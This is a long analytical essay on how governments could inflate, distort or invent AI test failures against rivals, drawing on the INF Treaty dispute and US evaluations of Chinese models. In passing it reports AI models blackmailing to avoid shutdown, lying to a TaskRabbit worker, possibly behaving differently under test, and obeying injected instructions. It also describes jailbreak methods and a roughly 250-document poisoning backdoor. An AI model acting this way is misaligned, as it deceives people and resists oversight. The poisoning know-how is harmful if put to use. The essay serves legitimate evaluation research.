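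The remaining charge had substance. The United States was putting missile interceptors in Romania and Poland in a land version of the Mk-41, the launcher from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia called this a flagrant violation. The Congressional Research Service thought Russia's reasoning seemed "somewhat logical" but did not fit the treaty, which covered only launchers for ground-launched missiles. American officials added that the land version lacked the software and equipment for Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service conceded that Russia would be hard to convince, since the treaty did not require the two versions to look different.

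Postol (2019) went further in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty*, arguing that the sites could store and launch Tomahawks. The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* called the necessary changes relatively simple. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) treated the launcher charge as Russia's most serious and suggested letting Russian experts open some of the launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* therefore made the answer to that charge sound more decisive than it was when it reported that the congressional researchers had refuted all three charges.

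*US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk-41 launcher, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. According to SpaceWar, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told reporters that the Americans must have been working on such missiles long before they withdrew from the treaty. The test proved that a land-based Mk-41 could fire a Tomahawk, but not that the launchers in Romania could do so as installed.

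The counter-charges were of some use to Moscow because they turned a question about one Russian missile into a quarrel between two accused parties. Moore thought Russia had made them public only because of the American accusation. When the treaty's dispute commission met in November 2016, both sides raised complaints and settled nothing. A statement from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) described the launcher charge as a way of deflecting blame, and accused Moscow of playing on the fears of America's allies.

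The charges also gave Russia something to trade. In January 2019, according to press reports, its diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans demonstrated that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused because looking at a missile would not show how far it flies. Russia then showed the missile's canister to the press and foreign officers, and NATO officials stayed away from what they considered a publicity event. Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that President Putin proposed another exchange of inspections in 2020, covering the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. In The Moscow Times' *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change* (2025), the analyst Pavel Podvig argued that Washington could have taken up Russia's 2020 offer of a mutual halt to deployment and testing. That offer may have been sincere,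 and a charge that is useful in bargaining can also be partly right.

The Congressional Research Service suggested that Russia may have used the opening of the Romanian site in May 2016 as an excuse to prepare its missile for deployment, which followed that December. This is an inference based mainly on the timing. The site can't be the reason Russia built the missile, since Coats dated the missile's development to the mid-2000s.

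If Russia made the charges to hold off the United States, they failed. SIPRI noted that if Moscow had hoped to force broader talks, it had only provoked countermeasures. In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which allowed a party to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Russia suspended its own participation the same day. This left Russia free of the treaty, with the United States as the party that had withdrawn. Pomper had warned in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Resolve the INF Treaty Crisis* that strong American retaliation without clear public evidence could give Russia an excuse to abandon the treaty.

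Public evidence came six years after the treaty had ended. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported a Ukrainian official's count of 23 firings of the 9M729 since August of that year. In a February 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, two sets of outside experts judged that photographed debris very probably came from the missile. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters could not verify where the photographs were taken, but the evidence against Russia's denial is now strong.

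### When inflating a finding pays

A government tempted to inflate a finding can weigh the possible gain against the risk of exposure. Let G be the extra gain from the inflated claim, over and above what an honest report would bring, if people believe it. Let C be the cost of being caught, and p the chance of being caught. Inflating pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × C

or, rearranged, when p is less than G / (G + C).

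Suppose that G is 10 and C is 30. Southland should then exaggerate only if its chance of exposure is below 25 per cent. If it shares a prompt but reports triple the true failure rate, a neutral laboratory will catch it perhaps nine times in ten, so the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 27. If it reports the rate honestly but claims that Northland planned the failure, the chance of exposure may be only one in ten, so the expected gain is 9 and the expected loss is 3. A calculating state would therefore be more likely to exaggerate causes and harm than results others can rerun.

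The formula assumes that a state loses the whole gain when others catch it. That is true only if they catch it quickly. If the third country has already signed a contract with Southland's companies, or Southland has already left the treaty, it keeps much of what it won. Call the part it keeps K. Inflating now pays when p is less than G / (G − K + C). Late exposure probably also costs less, because the officials responsible have moved on and other governments have newer quarrels. With G still at 10, and invented values for the rest:

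| When others expose the claim | Gain the state keeps (K) | Cost of exposure (C) | Inflating pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts on it | 0 | 30 | 25% |
| After a year | 5 | 25 | 33% |
| After five years | 8 | 15 | 59% |
| After the treaty has ended | 10 | 8 | Any chance |

In the last row, even certain exposure would not deter Southland, because it keeps a gain of 10 and loses only 8. Russia's false denials about the 9M729 missile were defensive, while its counter-charges were accusations, but delay has the same effect on both. By the time anyone could photograph the missile's debris, the INF Treaty had already ended, so exposure could no longer put it at risk.

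Propaganda keeps much of its value even if the exaggeration is exposed within weeks. Bargaining pressure usually disappears once the exaggeration is exposed, unless the other side has already signed something. A state that used the exaggeration as an excuse for leaving no longer needs it once it has left.

Real officials don't calculate like this, and some wouldn't think they were exaggerating. If Southland's experts already believe that Northland cheats, they may sincerely read an ambiguous failure as deliberate. They would then put the chance of exposure near zero, so a higher penalty would hardly deter them.

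### What being caught costs

The accuser's largest loss from exposure is probably that others stop believing it when it is right. Suppose Southland expects to find ten real failures over the next decade, each worth 5 if others believe it. If exposure cuts the chance of belief from 80 to 40 per cent, Southland loses 10 × 5 × 0.4 = 20, which is two-thirds of the C of 30 in the example. Exposure may also discredit the true part of the same report. Northland's model did write the code 40 times, but few people will care after Southland is caught lying about intent.

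A state that plans to leave the treaty expects no later findings, so it doesn't count that 20. Its loss from exposure falls to 10, and exaggerating a failure is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. A state that everyone already distrusts also has little credibility to lose.

Northland can also retaliate by inflating its own findings about Southland's models. This frightens states whose models have embarrassing flaws, which includes nearly every state with capable models. But the threat discourages lying only if liars face worse retaliation than honest accusers do. Russia answered an American accusation that now looks true with three of its own, so honesty did not protect the United States from counter-accusations. If Northland will retaliate whether or not an accusation is accurate, the threat gives Southland little reason to avoid exaggerating.

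Northland could also end the testing. Southland would then lose its access to Northland's models, which may be worth more to its government than any single headline. The threat is awkward to carry out, because a host that expels the testers just after they accuse it looks guilty. It also works only while the testers still have access. Inspections under the INF Treaty, for example, ended in 2001, long before either side publicly accused the other. Some agreements could also add formal penalties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for abusive inspection requests.

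Experts risk their own reputations by overstating a failure. If a researcher signs a false report, foreign colleagues may stop collaborating with her and journals may distrust her papers, even after her government has dropped the issue. She may therefore refuse to write that Northland planned the failure when she has seen no evidence of it. She has less reason to refuse if the report is anonymous or secret, or if her career depends entirely on the ministry that wants the stronger claim. The ministry can also leave her report unchanged and make the accusation in its own press release.

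## How can a test result be overstated or invented?

A ministry can overstate its experts' findings in a press release, but the experts may already have overstated them when they ran the tests. They choose how many attempts to make, which copy of the model to test and how to score its answers. Any of these choices can make a small failure look large, and an honest tester could defend most of them.

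### Trying until the model fails

Suppose Northland's model writes the relay-disabling code at random, once in every 1,000 tries. Let p be the chance of failure on a single try and n the number of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of failure on each try, is 1 in 1,000, a tester has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. A failure ten times rarer has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tries. Southland could then truthfully announce that it had got the code out of Northland's model, and many readers would think the model often writes it.

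AI researchers mislead one another this way even when no rival states are involved. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study of two methods for getting forbidden answers out of Meta's Llama 2. The newer method seemed to work on 89 per cent of the forbidden questions and the older one on 31 per cent. But the newer method collected 392 answers to each question and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the older one collected only one. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include a harmful one 98 per cent of the time.

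The team then asked a smaller Llama 2 model 160 forbidden questions 50 times each, without any attack method and with the randomness of its word choice set high. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the questions. An earlier study had asked the same questions once each and reported 31 per cent. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had scored 88 per cent with about 50 tries per question, so most of its apparent success may have come from repetition. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different scorers.

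A best-of-50 score is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could get, because attackers can also try repeatedly. The score misleads when the tester leaves out the number of tries or compares it with another model's one-try score.

Choosing among wordings has a similar effect. Suppose Southland writes 50 versions of its prompt, each of which gets the code 5 per cent of the time, and runs each version 20 times. The chance that at least one version gets the code four times or more is about 55 per cent. Southland could then report in good faith that this version works one time in five. Fresh runs of the same prompt would bring the figure back towards 5 per cent.

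All this distorts the claim about how often the failure happens, but not the claim that it exists. Northland can count Southland's attempts in its log, unless Southland had the model's weights. In that case, only Southland knows how many attempts it made.

### Testing a model nobody uses

The host may have switched off some safeguards for the test. Suppose the company's filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous answers before a customer sees them. A model that writes the code one time in five with the filter off will deliver it one time in a hundred with the filter on. Testing without the filter is still worth doing, because anyone who stole the weights would run the model that way. But a report that gives only the one-in-five figure overstates how often a customer would get the code.

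A tester can get a similar result from an old version of the model or from unusual settings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the randomness of Llama 2's word choice barely changed how often a single try got a harmful answer, except at the highest settings. But many questions that had almost no chance of getting a harmful answer now had a small one, which led to a much higher score over 49 tries.

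Test conditions can also make the host's system look better than it is. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out that any test assumes a system behaves in use as it did in the test. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, and they expect that advanced AI systems may also come to behave differently under test. A rival therefore has good reason to test under harsh and unusual conditions, but it could also use this possibility to dismiss every clean result, which would leave Northland unable to pass.

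Testing a model under unusual conditions distorts the claims about how often it fails and how much harm the failure does. If the treaty covers only models on sale, such testing also distorts the claim of a breach. Northland will notice immediately because it knows which versions it has released and with what settings. Third parties will notice only if the report states the version and settings tested.

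### Scenarios with one way out

To test how a model behaves in an emergency, testers have to invent one. Southland might tell Northland's model that it works for Northland's army, that war will start within the hour, and that cutting Southland's power is the only way to save Northland's cities. If the model then writes code to cut the power, Southland could announce that Northland's AI is ready to attack Southland.

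Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised tests of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers collected their chimps' most impressive signs and treated them as sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later went through recordings of his own chimp, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing.

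Summerfield and colleagues complained that scheming studies often relied on anecdotes, lacked comparison groups and described machines in terms of beliefs and desires. In one case, OpenAI's model GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Accounts of the case often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Another study counted an unexpected chess move as possible cheating because it might be meant to confuse the opponent, but a bad move would look the same.

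Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025), the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, said that when the model found a harmless option, such as emailing the chief executive, the team wrote into the scenario that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept closing off options until the harmful one was the best one left. Lynch added that nobody had told the model to make the threat, and that it could always have accepted being replaced.

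Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, defended it by saying that its write-ups had stated prominently that it was a stress test and did not represent normal use. His co-author Sören Mindermann thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading of Summerfield's paper would suggest, and the paper says that they don't all apply to every study. Harry Mayne wrote in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that one example is enough to prove that a threat exists but does not show how often the behaviour would occur in practice. Mayne suspects that frightening demonstrations bring in more money and talent than they misdirect, but somewhat damage the field's credibility.

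In the Northland dispute, the value of the war scenario depends on what Northland promised in the treaty. If it promised that its model will never write such code, getting the code once, even through a far-fetched story, breaks the promise, and Southland doesn't need a comparison group. If Southland claims that the model is inclined to attack, it must show that the model also does so in ordinary settings. It should also test the same conflict with a harmless subject. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as it did between two alarming options, the alarming story explains little of its behavior.

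Some language about motives is hard to avoid, because deceiving people means intending them to believe something false. Between states it does extra damage, because a reader can go from "the model wanted to cut the power" to "Northland wanted to cut the power". The scenario then distorts the claim about why the failure happened as well as the claim about how often it happens. Anyone who reads the full scenario can see the problem without technical training. If Southland keeps the scenario secret, only Northland can find it, in its own log. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents that users reported online, gives a case no points unless the AI went beyond what the prompt was engineered to produce. By that rule, Southland's war story would probably score zero.

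David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took Summerfield's paper as proof that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". A host government could make the same claim to dismiss a sound finding.

### Generous scoring

A large test can produce many thousands of answers, so testers usually have another AI model or a simple program decide whether each one counts as a failure.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) retested a reported jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Other researchers had claimed that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, and had published the opening of an answer that looked like bomb instructions. When Souly's team repeated the experiment and read the full answers, they found nothing that would help anyone build a bomb.

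The team then had five people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 on how far the jailbreak had succeeded, and compared their ratings with those of older automatic scorers. The crudest scorer counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and on average rated answers 0.48 higher than people did. Four others were between 0.15 and 0.35 too high, and one was 0.16 too low. The team also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. The code that Southland extracts with a bizarre prompt may therefore be worse than the model's normal work, and may not switch off any relay.

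The StrongREJECT scorer gives refusals zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. It agreed with human ratings much better than other scorers did, and its scores were only 0.012 too high on average. But its instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), tell the scoring model to pick the higher mark when unsure. An incorrect answer can also score well if it is specific and convincing.

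Later researchers have found that automatic scorers remain unreliable, especially on answers to adversarial prompts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers from Munich and Montreal attacked four models, kept the answers that the StrongREJECT scorer marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The paper's percentages contradict its counts, but the counts imply that people judged about 78 per cent of these answers harmless. On average, four other scorers did only slightly better than a coin flip on this set. They probably do better in ordinary use, because the set contained only answers that one scorer had already flagged. The human labels don't measure danger, since the labellers counted malicious code as harmful whether or not it would run.

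One of the attacks in that study makes up to 10,000 attempts per question. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. By the formula for repeated attempts, 10,000 attempts are almost certain to produce at least one "success". A tester who did not read the answers would report a failure that does not exist.

Scorers can also undercount harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic scorers with human judgements of 596 answers. The published error rates imply that for every 100 harmful answers people found, a classifier built for the task would flag about 117 answers, while three general chat models would flag between about 7 and 80. Southland could choose the classifier and Northland the chat model that flags the fewest, and each could cite a published study to defend its choice.

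Testers can also overstate a result by defining success loosely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scorers and counted answers that people had labelled "partially successful" as successes. That is reasonable when comparing scorers, but a tester who did the same could report half-finished code as a successful attack. Testers can also pad the list of forbidden questions with ones that are not clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues found one list that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten questions on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the rest were borderline. The study that used the list had reported a success rate of over 80 per cent on those ten questions against two OpenAI models.

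*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that people from different cultures can judge the same content differently. Rival states will disagree about what is harmful more than researchers do, and a government that treats criticism of its leaders as harmful could report a very high failure rate for a foreign chatbot.

Generous scoring mainly inflates the claims about frequency and harm. Anyone who can read the answers and understands the subject could catch it. But if the answers do contain attack code, Southland has a good reason not to publish them, so a neutral laboratory with relay engineers on its staff would have to check them.

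### No comparison, and the word "backdoor"

A tester can make a model's failure rate of one in five sound terrible by not reporting that four other companies' models fail one time in four. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used the same test to check whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no sabotage, and separately reported that two Claude models frequently refused to do parts of the work. A tester with a motive to exaggerate could have tested only one Claude model and called its refusals obstruction.

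Comparisons between models can also mislead, because a scorer may make different errors on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which two models each fail half the time and the scorer is right about 80 per cent of the time for both. But the scorer raises more false alarms and misses fewer real failures for one model, so that model's measured failure rate is 60 per cent and the other's is 46 per cent. They also cite a real case in which two scorers often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made this mistake with other models. Southland could therefore run its own model and Northland's through the same scorer, in good faith, and wrongly conclude that Northland's was worse.

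The missing comparison matters most for the claim about cause, because if unrelated models write the same relay code just as often, Northland probably didn't train its model to do it. This is among the easiest distortions for outsiders to notice, since any university can try the prompt on other publicly sold models if Southland has released the prompt.

Loaded words also mislead readers about the cause of a failure. AI researchers often use "backdoor" for behaviour that appears only under specific conditions, such as a trigger phrase in the prompt, and in their experiments an outsider usually plants it. In politics the word suggests that the manufacturer planted it. A report that Northland's model "has a backdoor" could therefore be true in the researchers' sense but false as newspapers would understand it.

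A neutral laboratory can partly check whether "backdoor" is the right label. A backdoor should respond to its trigger but not to similar phrases. If a dozen paraphrases of Southland's prompt also get the code, an ordinary gap in the safety training is a better explanation. A narrow trigger would support the label, but it wouldn't show who planted the backdoor. A lawyer or journalist can check that part by asking what evidence of intent the report contains.

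### How small choices add up

Suppose Northland's model writes dangerous code in 1 per cent of tries, and the company's filter blocks 90 per cent of it. A customer who asks for the code gets it one time in 1,000. Southland tests with the filter off, which raises the rate to 1 per cent. Southland's scorer catches every real failure but also flags 3 per cent of harmless answers, which brings the measured rate to about 4 per cent. Southland makes 50 tries per question and counts the question as a failure if the scorer flags any of them. It reports that Northland's model fails on 87 per cent of questions.

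Nobody in this example has lied, and Southland's experts could defend each step. But if they had tested a friendly country's model, they might have read the flagged answers and noticed that most were harmless.

### Experts who believe they are neutral

Daniel Murrie and colleagues studied this kind of bias in court experts in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They trained 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for two days on two tools for judging how dangerous an offender is. Three weeks later, 108 of them came back to do what they believed was work on a large legal case, for about $400. Each met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence, and made remarks that gently favoured his side. The experts then all scored the same files of real sex offenders, three or four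 each.

Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest effect size, d, was 0.85, which means the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 times the spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average expert in the prosecution group gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the defence group.

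One of the tools was the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist that leaves much to the expert's judgement. The prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on it on average, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large less than 3 per cent of the time. The difference between the two sides was smaller on the other tool, the more structured Static-99R. Not every expert was biased, but when the researchers later sent participants their scores, the participants tended to think that other kinds of expert were at risk of bias.

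The effect is not always so clear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's statement in an abuse case. Participants working for the defence gave more weight to the evidence against the statement than those working for the victim's side, but did not rate it significantly less credible. Half the participants used intelligence analyst Richards Heuer's structured method of checking each piece of evidence against several explanations, but this made no significant difference. The participants worked online for a voucher worth a few euros, so they had weaker ties to their side than Murrie's experts.

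Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Murrie's team assigned each expert to a side, so that choice can't explain their result. A government's red team would probably have both problems, because people who distrust Northland are more likely to volunteer to test its models, and they would then spend years working for Southland, whereas Murrie's experts spent 15 minutes with a lawyer.

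Testing AI models is different work from assessing offenders, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the difference between the two tools probably does. Deciding whether a relay on a workbench switched off takes little judgement, so even a partisan team should get that right. Estimating how much damage an attacker could do, or explaining why the model behaves as it does, takes much more, and a whole team could skew its answers to both in the same direction without anyone noticing.

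### Inventing a failure

The simplest way to fabricate a failure is to type up a conversation that never took place. All five claims are then false. If Southland used a private interface, Northland will find no such conversation in its log, but other governments may suspect that Northland deleted it. They could check whether the conversation took place if both sides signed a log as the test proceeded.

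If a forger claims that a prompt causes a failure one time in five, a neutral laboratory can expose the lie by rerunning the prompt. A claimed rate of one in 1,000 is much harder to disprove, because the laboratory would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule it out with 95 per cent confidence. This is practical when each run is a short answer, but much less so when each run is a day-long task. A forger who claims to have seen the failure only once, under conditions that nobody can recreate, is even harder to expose.

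Southland could also run a different model and pass it off as Northland's. Souly and colleagues used a model called Dolphin in their scoring study. Its makers had trained it to undo its safety training, and it often gave high-quality harmful answers. If Southland holds the weights of Northland's model, it can retrain that model to write the code. This is probably harder to spot, because the answers would still read like those of Northland's model. The code may switch off a relay, so the claim about harm may be true, but the other four claims are false. Northland can run the prompt on its own copy, though Southland may reply that Northland has repaired the model since. If Northland's company publishes the model's weights, any laboratory can download the original and check.

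A tester can also use the right model but publish only part of the prompt. Southland could first instruct the model to treat every request as a line in a film script, and then publish only the question and the answer. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues objected that this might show only that models follow instructions. They could raise the objection because the researchers had disclosed the instruction. In Southland's report, the model did write the code, but the claims about frequency and cause are false. If Southland used a private interface, Northland can find the missing instruction in its log. A neutral laboratory that runs the published prompt will mostly get refusals, but it won't know why.

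### Planting a flaw and then finding it

AI companies train their models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

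Making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it produce working attack code. In a separate experiment, the team planted examples in the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests only when it saw the trigger, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. An outsider would find it harder to plant examples at that stage, because companies don't collect all of that data from the public web. In another of the team's tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The experiments also don't show whether a few hundred documents would be enough for much larger models.

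Southland could use the method to frame Northland. It would publish the documents, wait for Northland's company to train a model on them, and then have its own testers prompt the model with the trigger phrase. This scenario is hypothetical. The study tested whether planting works and does not describe anyone using it against a rival.

If it worked, replication would help Southland, because the prompt would succeed in every laboratory that tried it. Southland would be right that the flaw existed and about how often it appeared, and might be right about the harm. But its claim that Northland put the flaw there would be false, so its claim of a breach would probably be false too.

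Northland could search its training data for the trigger phrase, if it had kept the data. Finding documents containing it would show how the flaw got in but not who wrote them, and Southland could say that Northland had planted them itself. The testers' log might help more, because testers who stumble on an odd phrase usually make failed attempts first, while testers who already know it may type it almost immediately. A neutral laboratory could also try the phrase on other companies' models. If several of them responded, the flaw probably came from public text they had all used, and Southland's own models might have the flaw too.

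## What do US and Chinese claims about each other's AI show?

The closest real cases to Southland's report on Northland are American tests of Chinese AI models and Chinese accusations about Claude Code and an Nvidia chip. None of these was an inspection that both countries had agreed to. The accusers worked with whatever they could download or buy, and no treaty obliged them to show their evidence. Outsiders could check some of the claims in an afternoon but could hardly check others.

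### American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. President Trump directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, it reported on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

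According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or sets of tasks for comparing models. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Another American model performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model and cost 35 per cent less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

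The gap was much wider on safety. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to obey the attacker than agents running on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment.

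If attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's agents and 1 per cent of the time against American ones, the ratio would be 12. It would also be 12 if the rates were 96 and 8 per cent. Readers who saw only the ratio could not tell whether attacks rarely worked on American agents or nearly always worked on DeepSeek's.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond the test results when he called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests measured how easily someone could misdirect the models. The danger to a particular company depends on what it lets the model do, who can send the model messages, and what filters are in place, none of which CAISI tested.

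Eric Hartford, who develops the uncensored Dolphin models, called CAISI's report on DeepSeek a "hit piece". *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) stresses that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or of DeepSeek's models sending data to China. That is correct, but NIST's summary alleges neither, so he was mostly answering the panic that followed online. He also objected, fairly, that outsiders could not reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. He was wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because one of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public.

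Hartford did not dispute that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak. He blamed a smaller budget for safety training, and nothing in NIST's summary contradicts that. So the American government and one of its angriest critics agreed that the failure existed but disagreed about what it meant.

CAISI's next report was more measured. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. CAISI's own scores were slightly more favorable than that conclusion. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 against 36.7 for DeepSeek V3.1, and on one mathematics test it beat every American model in the comparison.

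CAISI also found that the model followed Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic. A tester seeking a headline could have published only the Chinese figure, or one defending Moonshot only the English figure, but CAISI published both. Scores like these depend heavily on the language of the questions, which also matters for interpreting the 2025 finding that DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models.

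### Is DeepSeek eight months behind?

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, was about as good as American models that were two months old. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI's claim was about ability rather than a safety failure, but it is the best example of critics checking a government's method in detail.

CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

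pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results together and converted the abilities into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 14 times in 15.

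The scores behind these points, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
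| FrontierScience | Science problems | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and was within five points on two more. Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that its deficit comes almost entirely from the top three rows. They objected that CAISI had run only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, that PortBench was private, and that CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

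The weighting made these three benchmarks matter even more. CAISI weighted five subjects equally. In the V4 Pro evaluation, hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, and PortBench was one of two in software. If the weights applied only to the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, those three made up half of its result, and the three mathematics tests together made up only a fifth.

CAISI has good answers to some of these criticisms. It disclosed both the estimate and the different scoring. It said it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out picking the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The mathematics tests also could not show much of a gap, because every leading model scored above 90 per cent.

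Private benchmarks also have an advantage, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks with published data and code, found that models with public weights were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This supports CAISI's figure and suggests that DeepSeek's comparison looked favorable partly because it used public tests. It does not show that CAISI's private test was fair.

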